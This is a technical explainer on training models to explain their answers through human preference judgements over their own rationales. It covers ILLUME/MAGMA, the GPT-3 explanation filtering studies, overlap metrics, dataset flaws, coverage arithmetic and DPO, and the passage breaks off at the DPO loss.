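# Preference feedback on model-written rationales: how it works and when a little human judgement is enough

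## Rationales, written examples and preference judgements

Preference feedback on rationales is a method for training an AI model to explain its answers. A rationale, which researchers also call an explanation, is a short text by a model or a person about why an answer is right. The model writes several rationales for one answer, people mark the ones they find convincing, and those marks guide what the model produces afterwards. The older method is to have people write the rationales and train the model to imitate them.

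*ILLUME* (Brack, Schramowski and colleagues, 2023) includes a simple example in which the question is what type of animal a picture shows, and the answer is "giraffe". Over successive rounds of training, the model gave different reasons for this answer. "It has long legs and neck" is a good reason that anyone who has seen a giraffe would accept. "It is a giraffe" only repeats the answer. "They are standing and eating" describes the picture but doesn't explain the answer, since zebras also stand and eat.

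There are two ways to teach a model to mention the neck. One is to train it on demonstrations, which are rationales that people have written in full. The other is to give it preference feedback, which is any judgement on existing rationales that requires no writing. The judge assesses candidates, which are alternative rationales the model has written for the same question and answer. A candidate is fitting if the judge accepts it as a good reason. In the basic version of the method the judge is a person, but a text-overlap score or another model can be used instead.

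Brack and colleagues used questions about images and a model called MAGMA. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, used text and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Newer models have long since overtaken both. Both studies gave the model the correct answer from the dataset and asked it only to explain why that answer was right. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this because, in pilot studies, they found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer.

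That doesn't show how the model would have reached an answer of its own. Plausibility is how convincing a rationale is to people, and faithfulness is how well it reports what led the model to its answer. A judge who sees only the question, the answer and the candidate rationale can assess only plausibility. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) warned in *WT5?!* that a model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

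### Four forms of judgement

The simplest judgement to ask of a person is whether an explanation is acceptable. Wiegreffe and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, a question with its correct answer and five candidate explanations from GPT-3. Workers accepted or rejected each explanation separately and could reject all five. They took a median of 35 to 39 seconds to judge the set, or seven to eight seconds per explanation, and were paid 20 cents for it.

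In Brack and colleagues' scheme, the model writes up to 25 candidate rationales for one picture and question, and the judge marks those that fit. This produces the same data as a separate yes-or-no verdict on each candidate, because unmarked candidates count as rejected. The judge's work is different, however, because most candidates early in training are unusable (Brack and colleagues call the unfiltered batch "jabber"), so the judge scans for the exceptions. On their benchmark datasets, an overlap score replaced the human judge.

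People can often choose the better of two texts when they would struggle to say how good either one is, because the choice requires no standard of acceptability. Wiegreffe and colleagues showed raters two explanations of the same answer and asked which explained it best, allowing ties; the median time was about 30 seconds per pair. However, the preferred explanation may still be bad. For example, a rater who had to choose between "it is a giraffe" and "they are standing and eating" could pick one, but the model would learn nothing about giraffes from that choice.

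Ratings on a scale provide the most information and require the most effort from the judge. Brack and colleagues used a five-point scale with the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), a set of photographs that people had rated for how immoral their content is. The model had to explain why an image was immoral, and human raters graded its reasons as excellent (1), satisfactory (2), weak but in the right direction (3), or poor or unrelated (4). Grade 5 was for gibberish, which an automatic check had already removed. For training, they counted grades 1 and 2 as fitting and the rest as not, reducing the scale to accept or reject. The finer grades were useful mainly for measuring progress.

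Wiegreffe and colleagues split their rating into separate questions. Raters first saw the explanation alone and said whether it was true and whether it was grammatical. Then they saw the question and answer, and said whether the explanation added anything new, whether the new information supported the answer, and whether there was enough of it. This took about a minute per explanation. In a separate run, raters gave an overall verdict of acceptable or not.

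### Common sense and the datasets

In this work, "human common sense" means everyday knowledge that most people would accept without argument, such as that giraffes have long necks or that people in costumes are probably at some event. Researchers measure it indirectly, either by asking people whether they approve of a rationale or by computing how close the rationale is to the dataset's reference explanation, which a person wrote earlier for the same question.

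Approval is a rough measure. Wiegreffe and colleagues had three people judge every candidate and, in testing, accepted only those with three yeses. The judges often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.34 for commonsense questions and 0.39 for natural language inference. All the workers lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, so "most people" means most people in a fairly narrow group.

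Three of the datasets that supply reference explanations use images. Park, Hendricks and colleagues introduced two of them, VQA-X and ACT-X, in *Multimodal Explanations* (2018). VQA-X has 41,817 explanations for 32,886 question-answer pairs about everyday photographs. Annotators had to write what comes after the word "because", according to *Attentive Explanations* (2017), an earlier abstract on the same data. Park and colleagues left out questions like the colour of a banana, which people don't know how to explain, and looked for questions that a person has to be at least nine years old to answer. ACT-X covers 18,030 images of 397 activities, with three explanations per image, each completing the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because". The third dataset, introduced in *CLEVR-X* (Salewski, Koepke and colleagues, 2022), has computer-generated pictures of cubes, balls and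 cylinders and 3.6 million explanations. A program generates each explanation by tracing which objects the answer depends on and filling in a sentence template.

The text datasets cover two tasks, commonsense question answering and natural language inference. CommonsenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, each with five options. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, created CoS-E by having people explain the correct answers. ECQA is a later set of explanations for the same questions, in which annotators also had to say why the other options are wrong. SNLI is a dataset for natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. The e-SNLI dataset adds human explanations for SNLI's roughly 569,000 sentence pairs.

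Researchers still use and cite these collections. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) used VQA-X and CLEVR-X to study how explanations affect users, and *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) still describes VQA-X using the original paper's overlap scores.

### ROUGE-L and CIDEr

ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Call its length LCS, for longest common subsequence. Then

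precision P = LCS / number of words in the candidate

recall R = LCS / number of words in the reference

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

Some versions of the score give recall a little more weight. One VQA-X question asks whether a photograph was taken at an event, and the reference explanation for "yes" is "People are dressed up in costumes". A model trained with Brack and colleagues' method wrote "there are people in costumes". The longest series of words the two share is "people in costumes", which is three of the candidate's five words (P = 0.6) and three of the reference's six (R = 0.5). The score is therefore 0.55, though Brack and colleagues report 0.5. When they used the score in place of a human judge, a candidate needed at least 0.7 to count as fitting. The model's explanation is good but would fail, because the score compares words rather than meaning.

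CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive phrases. It splits each text into runs of one, two, three and four words. A run's weight rises with how often it occurs in the text and falls with how common it is in the references for the whole dataset, so "there is a" gets almost no weight and "long neck" gets a lot. For each run length, the score is the cosine similarity between the candidate's list of weights and the reference's, averaged over all the references for that question. The final score is the average of these four scores, multiplied by a constant.

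Because of that constant, CIDEr scores are not percentages and can exceed 100. MAGMA scored 273 after training on the full set of CLEVR-X explanations. Scores also depend on how many references each question has, how long they are and how large their vocabulary is, so Brack and colleagues warn against comparing scores between datasets.

### Weaknesses of written explanations

An overlap score can be no better than the reference explanation it uses, and a model trained on demonstrations can learn their faults. Wiegreffe and colleagues say good written explanations are difficult and expensive to collect. More than 70% of existing free-text explanation datasets come from crowdworkers, who are paid by the piece and so have an incentive to write quickly.

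CoS-E is the worst case. One of its questions asks what you fill with ink to print; the answer is "printer" and the stored explanation is "health complications". Another asks about the result of applying for a job; the answer is "being employed" and the explanation is "being employed applying for job". Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 explanation datasets in *Teach Me to Explain*. They report that "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" is the explanation for 529 different CoS-E questions, about one in twenty, and suspect that a single annotator was responsible. GPT-3 reproduced the phrase when its prompt contained CoS-E examples.

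Narang and colleagues took 100 explanations from each dataset and asked five raters per explanation whether it supported the answer. By majority vote, 78% of the e-SNLI explanations did, compared with 16% of those in CoS-E. The researchers also wrote their own explanations for some CoS-E questions and scored them against the dataset's explanations with BLEU, another overlap measure. Their explanations scored 0.51 out of 100, while those from a model trained on CoS-E scored 5.17. Narang and colleagues think that such a model has partly learned the quirks of its references. A high overlap score on a dataset like this is therefore almost no evidence that a model's explanations are good.

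The other sets are better but also contain empty explanations. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a person on a horse jumping over a broken-down airplane, and the second says the person is training the horse for a competition. The correct label is neutral, meaning that the first sentence doesn't settle whether the second is true. The e-SNLI explanation, "the person is not necessarily training his horse", only restates that label. Salewski and colleagues found many such "x because x" explanations in e-SNLI-VE, a version of e-SNLI with pictures, and in VQA-X they found texts that merely describe the image. Explanations in e-SNLI had already been screened for 56 stock phrasings and sent back for rewriting if they matched, yet a later analysis still found 28 templates in the data. Wiegreffe and Marasović defend some of these, arguing that explanations of why one sentence implies another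 naturally take a few fixed forms. That seems right for "X is another form of Y", but much less so for the explanation about the horse.

A question usually has more than one good explanation, so better annotators would solve only part of the problem. When several people explained the same e-SNLI item, their texts overlapped little. Scoring a model against only one of them penalises it for producing any of the others. VQA-X reduces this problem in its validation and test sets, which have three reference explanations per question, but its training set has only one. CLEVR-X avoids careless annotators altogether, but its images show only coloured blocks.

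### From comparing summaries to judging explanations

Training on human judgements was used for other tasks before it was applied to explanations. Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 and Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 had people compare texts written by a language model, mostly summaries. They trained a second model to predict those choices, then trained the language model to write texts that the second model scored highly. OpenAI used the same method on requests of all kinds to train InstructGPT, its instruction-following model of 2022. Brack and colleagues name InstructGPT as the precedent for their own work.

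Research on explanations relied on demonstrations at the time. Rajani and colleagues trained language models on CoS-E and used the generated explanations to improve accuracy on CommonsenseQA. Narang and colleagues trained a model to append an explanation to its answer and found that it needed surprisingly few examples. With 100 written explanations from e-SNLI, it still beat the previous best overlap score, set by a model trained on the full dataset.

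People did judge model-written explanations during this period, but only to evaluate finished systems. In *Generating Rationales in Visual Question Answering*, Ayyubi, Tanjim and colleagues (2020) trained two systems on written rationales for film scenes, then asked three people which system's rationale better explained the answer for each of 100 scenes. The majority preferred the same system in 80 of them. These votes were reported as results and were not used to train any model.

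In 2021 Wiegreffe and Marasović recommended that dataset builders have a second group of people judge or edit explanations after collection, and noted that the rejected ones are useful as examples of bad explanations. In the same year, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues replaced crowd-written explanations with candidates written by GPT-3. They used crowdworkers' yes-or-no verdicts to train a filter that predicts whether people would accept a candidate. They took the idea from West and colleagues, who had filtered GPT-3's statements of commonsense facts in this way. West and colleagues could discard bad statements, but a system that explains answers has to produce an explanation for every question, even if all its candidates are poor. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues left GPT-3 itself unchanged, whereas Brack and colleagues, in 2023, trained the model that writes the explanations on its own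 accepted candidates.

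## Why choosing can replace writing, and what the model must already be able to say

A person who picks from a model's own rationales can only reward what the model has managed to write. The argument that this is enough starts with pretraining, when a language model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text and picks up a great deal of everyday knowledge. The model rarely states that knowledge as a reason when a prompt asks for one, but training on the good rationales among its own samples makes it more likely to do so. People can pick out the good rationales because recognising a good reason is easier than writing one.

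### Evidence for the argument

Brack and colleagues checked how much everyday knowledge their models had before training them. They compared three vision-language models, which take a picture and a text and write text in reply. MAGMA extends Luminous, a GPT-style language model. BLIP starts from BERT, a weaker language model, and OFA's developers trained it from scratch instead of building on a language model. On CommonsenseQA, where guessing scores 20%, Luminous answered 45.5% of questions correctly, BERT 21.5% and OFA 17.8%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge where guessing scores 50%, Luminous scored 77.4%, BERT 48.1% and OFA 51.9%. Only Luminous had much knowledge to draw on, and even it missed more than half of the CommonsenseQA questions.

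MAGMA also did best at explaining answers about photographs. On VQA-X, OFA just repeated the answer in 63% of cases and BLIP in 89%. For the photograph of people in costumes, both wrote "yes", while MAGMA wrote "the costumes", which is clumsy but identifies the right reason. A judge has little to choose from when most candidates are "yes", so Brack and colleagues used only MAGMA from then on. The comparison covers only three models, which differ in many other ways, so it doesn't prove that the underlying language model made the difference.

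There is better evidence from GPT-3 that a model can have knowledge that doesn't appear in its output. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 prompts containing 8 to 24 example questions with answers and explanations, drawn from a pool of 115. One version used explanations from crowd-written datasets, and the other used explanations the researchers had written for all 115 examples. Raters then compared GPT-3's output from the two versions. When the crowd explanations came from CoS-E, raters preferred the output from the researchers' prompts in 79.6% of comparisons and the other output in 6.9%. The split was 74.7% to 15.9% with ECQA and 42.4% to 30.8% with e-SNLI. The rest were ties.

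Nobody retrained GPT-3 between the two conditions, so a few better examples were enough to bring out explanations it could already write. Raters preferred these explanations to the originals in the CoS-E dataset by 78.9% to 7.2%, were evenly split on ECQA, and preferred the human text on e-SNLI by 49.6% to 40.7%. Choosing replaced the thousands of written explanations in a training set, but somebody still had to write 115 good ones for the prompts.

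In Brack and colleagues' examples, the tendency grows during training. One VQA-X photograph shows a kitchen, and the question is what room it is. Before training, MAGMA's best candidate was "it is kitchen". After one round of training it wrote "there is a refrigerator", and after three rounds "there is an oven and refrigerator", which matches the reference explanation word for word. MAGMA had never trained on that reference, only on its own accepted rationales.

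Human raters judged the rationales for the photographs of immoral scenes. For one photograph, they accepted none of MAGMA's early candidates, which included "The girl is lying on the grass". After one round of training on accepted rationales for other photographs, MAGMA wrote "It is displaying the act of bullying" for the same photograph. That round raised the share of fitting rationales across the 66 test photographs from 14% to 64%. Since MAGMA had itself written every rationale it trained on, the idea of bullying must have come from pretraining.

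The claim that recognising a reason is easier than composing one has the least direct support. Wiegreffe and colleagues call judging quicker and cheaper than writing, but they give times only for judging. For models, *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang and Block, 2024) starts from the observation that a language model is often better at checking a response than at producing one, but that depends on how the model checks. About four in five of the CommonsenseQA test questions had a candidate with unanimous human approval, but when Wiegreffe and colleagues took the candidate GPT-3 rated most probable, it had unanimous approval for 52% of the questions.

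### How much information a judgement carries

A judgement is quick to give partly because it contains so little. Information theory measures this in bits. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, and only if both outcomes are equally likely. When a judge accepts a fraction p of the candidates, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Wiegreffe and colleagues sampled explanations from GPT-3, and three judges unanimously approved 25.1% of those for CommonsenseQA and 11.3% of those for SNLI. Learning whether an explanation passed therefore gives about 0.81 bits of information for CommonsenseQA and 0.51 bits for SNLI.

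A judge who picks one of 25 candidates, or none, has 26 options, so the choice carries at most log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits of information. Early in training it carries far less, because the judge nearly always picks none. In the first round on VQA-X, only about 4% of items had a fitting candidate. If the judge picks at most one per item, the choice carries no more than 0.43 bits on average, with 0.24 for whether any candidate fits and 0.19 for which one.

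A written sentence carries much more information than a choice. A sentence to which the model gives probability P carries −log₂ P bits, so less predictable sentences carry more. If each word has a probability of one in sixteen, it carries four bits, and a ten-word explanation carries 40. Much of this information concerns wording. In one VQA-X item, the question is whether a man is enjoying himself, and the reference explanation is "he has a smile on his face". MAGMA wrote "he is smiling". A model trained on the reference learns to prefer the longer phrase but learns nothing more about the man.

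The judge contributes only verdicts on what the model writes. Someone with the model, the questions and the random numbers from the sampling could use those verdicts to rebuild the whole set of chosen rationales. Demonstrations can't be rebuilt this way, because their text comes from outside the model. Selection can therefore steer a model among the things it can already say, but it can't supply a fact or a line of reasoning that never appears in the samples.

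The model must already be able to say the reason with a reasonable probability. A particular sentence with probability 2^-40 would turn up only about once in a trillion samples, but a human judge doesn't need that exact sentence. Any wording that gives the reason will do, so the relevant probability is the combined probability of all such wordings.

### Coverage

Call that combined probability p. If someone draws n candidates independently, the chance that at least one is fitting is

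coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each candidate independently has probability p of fitting, a batch of 25 contains at least one fitting candidate 93% of the time when p = 0.1 and 22% of the time when p = 0.01. At p = 0.01, it would take about 230 candidates to reach 90%, and at p = 0, no number of candidates would be enough.

GPT-3's results allow a test of the formula. For each question, Wiegreffe and colleagues generated one greedy explanation, for which the model always takes the most probable next word, and four sampled ones, for which it draws each word at random according to its probability. The greedy explanation won unanimous approval for 46.3% of CommonsenseQA questions, compared with 25.1% for a sampled one. If the five results were independent, coverage would be

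1 − (1 − 0.463)(1 − 0.251)⁴ ≈ 0.83

The observed figure was 79.5%. The table repeats the calculation for SNLI and for a looser standard that requires only two of the three judges.

| Dataset and standard | Greedy | Each sampled | Predicted for five | Observed for five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CommonsenseQA, all three judges | 46.3% | 25.1% | 83% | 79.5% |
| SNLI, all three judges | 31.5% | 11.3% | 58% | 51.2% |
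| CommonsenseQA, at least two judges | 77.9% | 50.5% | 99% | 97.7% |
| SNLI, at least two judges | 51.0% | 23.5% | 83% | 79.5% |

Sampling made the average explanation worse but the best of five much better. That helps only if something can pick out the best one, so Wiegreffe and colleagues then trained a filter.

The observed figures are below the prediction in every row, with the largest gap on SNLI under the unanimous standard. The formula uses one p for all questions, but candidates fail more often on hard questions. Suppose p is 0.5 for half of the questions and zero for the other half. The average is 0.25, from which the formula predicts 68% coverage with four candidates. Actual coverage would be 47%, and no number of candidates could raise it above 50%. Strict workers could have a similar effect, because workers saw five candidates for a question together and a strict one might reject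 them all.

The looser standard raises SNLI coverage from about half of the questions to about four-fifths without any change to GPT-3, so coverage depends on the judge as well as the model. These figures are for a GPT-3 model from summer 2021, and current models very probably have a higher p on questions like these.

Brack and colleagues drew 25 candidates per item, but these didn't amount to 25 independent attempts. They drew five at each of five temperatures. Temperature, T, controls how strongly the model favours its most probable words. The model gives every possible next word i a score lᵢ, and the probability of choosing it is

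pᵢ = exp(lᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ / T)

If two words' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring word is about three times as likely as the other at T = 0.9, the highest setting. At T = 0.01, the lowest, it is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, so all five candidates at that setting will usually be identical. The low settings produce sensible but repetitive text, and the high ones produce varied text with a lot of nonsense.

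### Where MAGMA started

In the first round on VQA-X, Brack and colleagues found a fitting candidate for 1,207 items, about 4% of the training set. On ACT-X, the dataset of human activities, they found one for only 88 items, or 0.7%. To get even that many, they phrased the question five ways, which produced up to 125 candidates per image, and used two prompts to ask for the explanation.

These rates are low partly because the rationales were judged by the overlap score, with a threshold of 0.7. Even "it has long legs and neck" scored zero, so a human judge would have found higher coverage. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduced the number of accepted rationales from 1,207 to 234, and raising it to 0.9 reduced the number to 80.

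The method can still work when the starting rate is low, because training changes p. After each round, Brack and colleagues sampled again from the improved model and added the new fitting rationales to the training set. Training on good rationales for some pictures made the model more likely to produce good ones for others. Even so, by the last round the set covered only 12.0% of VQA-X items and 18.9% of ACT-X items.

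The items that contribute are the ones the model already finds easy, which makes training on them less effective. Brack and colleagues trained three versions of MAGMA on 1,207 VQA-X explanations each. The version trained on the model's own accepted rationales reached a CIDEr score of 48.9. Human-written references for the same items raised the score to 50.7, and human-written references for randomly drawn items raised it to 64.5. Using a more representative set of questions therefore helped far more than replacing the model's wording with a person's. A judge can't make the set more representative by choosing more carefully, because the missing questions have no acceptable rationales to choose from.

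### CLEVR-X, where training made things worse

On the computer-generated pictures of CLEVR-X, MAGMA's candidates were initially accepted by overlap score for 3,342 items, or 11.1%, nearly three times the starting rate on VQA-X. After Brack and colleagues trained the model on those candidates and sampled again, only 1,642 items, or 5.4%, had accepted candidates. The average ROUGE-L score on the validation set fell from 0.59 to 0.33 after one round and to 0.30 after two. CIDEr first rose from 15.2 to 20.6, then dropped to 14.9. ROUGE-L also fell on the training pictures, so the problem wasn't confined to unfamiliar images.

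Brack and colleagues blame weak logical reasoning. To explain an answer about a CLEVR-X picture, a model has to work out which objects the question refers to and how those objects relate to one another. Brack and colleagues argue that current language models can't learn this reasoning from a few training examples. They cite Zhang and colleagues, who found in 2022 that BERT learned statistical patterns in logic problems instead of the logic itself. Brack's team also doubts that writing text is the right way to train or test logical reasoning, and suggests methods that apply explicit rules of logic.

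The number of examples seems to matter. When Brack and colleagues trained MAGMA on the full set of CLEVR-X reference explanations, it reached a ROUGE-L score of 0.97. This shows it could learn to produce these sentences from enough demonstrations, though it doesn't prove the model had learned the underlying logic. Training it on a few thousand of its own rationales made it worse.

The judge may also have been at fault, though this is conjecture and Brack and colleagues don't propose it. CLEVR-X explanations come from templates, so a candidate can share most of its words with the reference and still give the wrong reason. For example, if the reference were "there is a small red cube behind the large green ball", the candidate "there is a small blue ball beside the large green ball" would have the wrong colour, shape and position. Yet it shares eight of its eleven words with the reference in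 the same order, so it would score 0.73 and pass. The score could therefore accept bad reasons on templated explanations, whereas its errors on photographs are mostly rejections of good reasons.

MAGMA's scores before training fit this idea. Its average ROUGE-L was already 0.59 on CLEVR-X, compared with 0.32 on VQA-X, as one would expect if stock phrasing inflated the scores. But the idea can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on false sentences in the right template should have kept using that template and kept its high overlap score. Instead the score fell by almost half in one round, so something else must also have gone wrong in training.

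Whatever the cause, 11.1% was a poor predictor of whether selection would work. In the coverage formula, p is the chance that the judge accepts a candidate. It doesn't measure how many accepted candidates are right, and if many are wrong, more coverage only adds bad training data.

### Bringing out ability or adding it

The argument for choosing is part of a wider dispute about post-training, all the training a language model receives after pretraining. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training" and later training mainly teaches it a format for its answers. They had trained a pretrained model to follow instructions well with 1,000 examples. Critics replied that on many tasks performance keeps improving with far more than 1,000 examples. The two sides often meant different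 things by "knowledge".

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give the hypothesis a measurable form. They ask how long a computer program must be to make a given model perform a task at a given level. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ,

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that has access to θ and scores at least δ on T

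The program may contain a prompt, a set of training examples or a small addition to the weights, and its length is measured in bits. The model compresses the prompts and training examples, so text to which it assigns high probability takes few bits. The hypothesis is that, given a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many difficult tasks.

For some tasks, a pretrained model needs very little added information to perform much better. Without adaptation, the pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Another program, of 3,992 bits, raised a smaller model's score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Pretraining was essential to these results.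 The best GSM8K score the researchers could get from a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version.

These results support the idea that a few bits of steering can bring out a lot of ability, but they don't mean that 4,358 yes-or-no verdicts would bring out as much. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it, which involved searching through task data and many settings. Their lengths are also upper bounds, since no method can guarantee finding the shortest program.

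They answer the critics by including the target score in the definition. Olmo3-32B reaches 78.4% on GSM8K with a program the size of a single image file, and much longer programs barely improve on that. Any further improvement may need far more information, which both sides can accept. The answer is fair, but it makes the hypothesis weaker than the original slogan, because what counts as "superficial" now depends on the target score.

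Huang and Block reach a similar view of self-improvement, in which a model judges its own outputs and trains on the best. They call this sharpening because it only shifts probability towards responses the model already rates highly and can't create information the model lacks. In their analysis, fine-tuning on selected samples is essentially the best possible method if the initial model has sufficient coverage. Reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps generating new attempts and receives rewards for them during training, can do better because exploration can make up for missing coverage. Brack and colleagues' method is somewhat similar, since they sampled again after every round. Their judge was also separate from the model, so each verdict could add a little information.

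Researchers disagree about how much exploration adds in practice. Most of the evidence comes from maths and programming, where a program can check the final answer and so act as an accept-or-reject judge. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with such a judge. It used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, which is coverage for final answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt success from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

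A model with hundreds of attempts might get some answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the original model had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution had correct reasoning. They found the same pattern with a vision-language model on maths problems that involve pictures, the closest this work comes to questions about photographs. Selection made the good attempts more frequent, but some rare ones disappeared.

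Training on another model's text had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on long worked solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its original version at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that demonstrations from a better teacher can introduce new patterns of reasoning, whereas the reinforcement learning they studied did not. MAGMA's results on CLEVR-X are similar. It failed with its own rationales, but after training on the full reference set, its output overlapped almost perfectly with the reference rationales.

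Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* why the hardest problems contribute nothing to training. In the common form of reinforcement learning they examine, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so the problem has no effect on the model. Similarly, an item is useless for training on chosen rationales if the judge rejects every candidate.

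Cai and colleagues add a few written solutions where the model produces too few correct attempts to choose from. They sample up to 256 attempts to find problems the model solves rarely or not at all. A teacher then writes solutions for 20 of them, half of each kind. The model trains on these solutions before reinforcement learning continues. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. The written solutions may not explain the whole gain, because they also matched the practice problems to each model's level. Cai and colleagues cite other work in which longer and carefully controlled reinforcement learning, without a teacher, enabled a model to solve problems it previously couldn't.

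No program can check everyday explanations, so these results apply to them only by analogy. The equivalent would be for people to write rationales for a small number of items whose candidates all fail, and to choose among the model's own rationales for the rest. Brack and colleagues instead left items without a fitting candidate out of the explanation training until a later round happened to produce one.

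## How the chosen rationales are used in training

Brack and colleagues trained MAGMA in a loop, with five steps in each round:

1. Prompt the model with a picture, a question, the correct answer and an opening for the rationale. For the kitchen photograph, the prompt contains "What room is this?", "Kitchen" and the words "seeing that", which the model has to continue.
2. Sample five candidates at each of five temperatures: 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The model chooses only among its 5,025 most probable tokens, a tenth of its vocabulary. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.)
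3. Mark the fitting candidates.
4. Add the marked rationales to the training set and fine-tune the model on it.
5. Return to the second step with the tuned model and sample new candidates.

The fine-tuning changes only the adapters, which are small layers inserted throughout the language model. The rest of MAGMA, including the part that processes pictures, stays the same. This saves computing power, but each dataset needs its own set of adapters.

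In principle, the loop ends when every question has a fitting rationale or the model stops improving. Without reference explanations to score the model against, it is hard to tell when that happens, so Brack and colleagues suggest watching the size of the training set. On VQA-X, the best scores came in the eighth and last round, when the set grew by only 4.6%, from 3,385 rationales to 3,541. They think growth below 5% may mean that further rounds won't help.

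They noticed this pattern afterwards, and it is only a rough guide. Growth on VQA-X had already dropped to 4.9% in the seventh round, and stopping there would have given a CIDEr score of 62.9 instead of 65.2. On ACT-X, growth was still 5.1% in the ninth and last round, although CIDEr had fallen from 65.8 to 65.0.

### Mixing in plain questions

The model trains on two tasks at once, answering questions and explaining answers. The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

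L(X, θ) = L_vqa(X^A, X^E, θ) + b · L_exp(X^E, θ)

b = n(X^A) / n(X^E)

X is the whole training set and θ stands for the adapter weights. X^E contains the items with accepted rationales. X^A contains other questions from the same dataset, drawn at random, with their correct answers but no rationales. L_vqa measures how badly the model predicts the answers in both sets, and L_exp how badly it predicts the accepted rationales. Both use the standard language-model loss, which for a text of tokens t₁ to tₙ is

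−log P(t₁) − log P(t₂ | t₁) − … − log P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The function n counts items, so b is the number of plain questions per rationale. Brack and colleagues used about ten, or roughly 12,000 plain questions alongside the 1,207 rationales in the first round on VQA-X. Multiplying the rationale loss by b keeps the answers from outweighing the rationales just because there are more of them.

The plain questions are meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it trains on something new. A few hundred short rationales are easy to overfit, and a model that overfits in one round writes worse candidates for the next. MAGMA can already answer questions about pictures, so practising this helps keep the model stable.

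Brack and colleagues tested this on ACT-X by training three versions of MAGMA for two rounds on the same accepted rationales.

| Training data | CIDEr | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 17.1 | 0.22 |
| Rationales only | 14.8 | 0.16 |
| Rationales, plus the answers to the same questions | 25.4 | 0.22 |
| Rationales and answers, plus extra plain questions | 43.7 | 0.32 |

Training on rationales alone made the model worse than no training. The extra questions made the biggest difference, even though they contain no explanations. Part of the gain may have come simply from training the last version on far more ACT-X photographs. The extra questions also need correct answers, which people supplied when they built the dataset, so the method still depends on other human labels even though preference feedback replaces written rationales.

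### What rejected candidates could teach

The loss has no term for rejected candidates, so the judge's decisions on them serve only to keep them out of the training set. In the first round on VQA-X, MAGMA could write up to 25 candidates for each of 29,459 training items, or about 736,000 in all, but only 1,207 items contributed a rationale.

Training on accepted rationales lowers the probability of other texts, because probabilities must add up to one, but it doesn't target bad rationales in particular. For example, a model trained on "it has a long neck" also becomes more likely to begin a rationale with "it", which is the first word of the bad rationale "it is a giraffe". Several training methods can discourage "it is a giraffe" more directly by also training on the fact that it was rejected.

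The oldest of these is reinforcement learning on a learned reward, the method behind InstructGPT. The second model, called the reward model, gives each output a score, or reward, and the difference between two rewards predicts which output people prefer. The language model is trained to increase its rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This method uses the rejected outputs too, because the reward model learns from them what a bad output looks like. But *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure as complex and often unstable. The procedure involves training more than one model and generating text throughout.

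They found a way to skip the reward model. For a given reward, the best language model π under that penalty has a known form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an output, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before this training. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

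r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is almost impossible to compute, but it is the same for every output to the same prompt. It therefore cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and a comparison needs only the difference. The result is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For a preferred output y_w and a rejected output y_l, its loss is

L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

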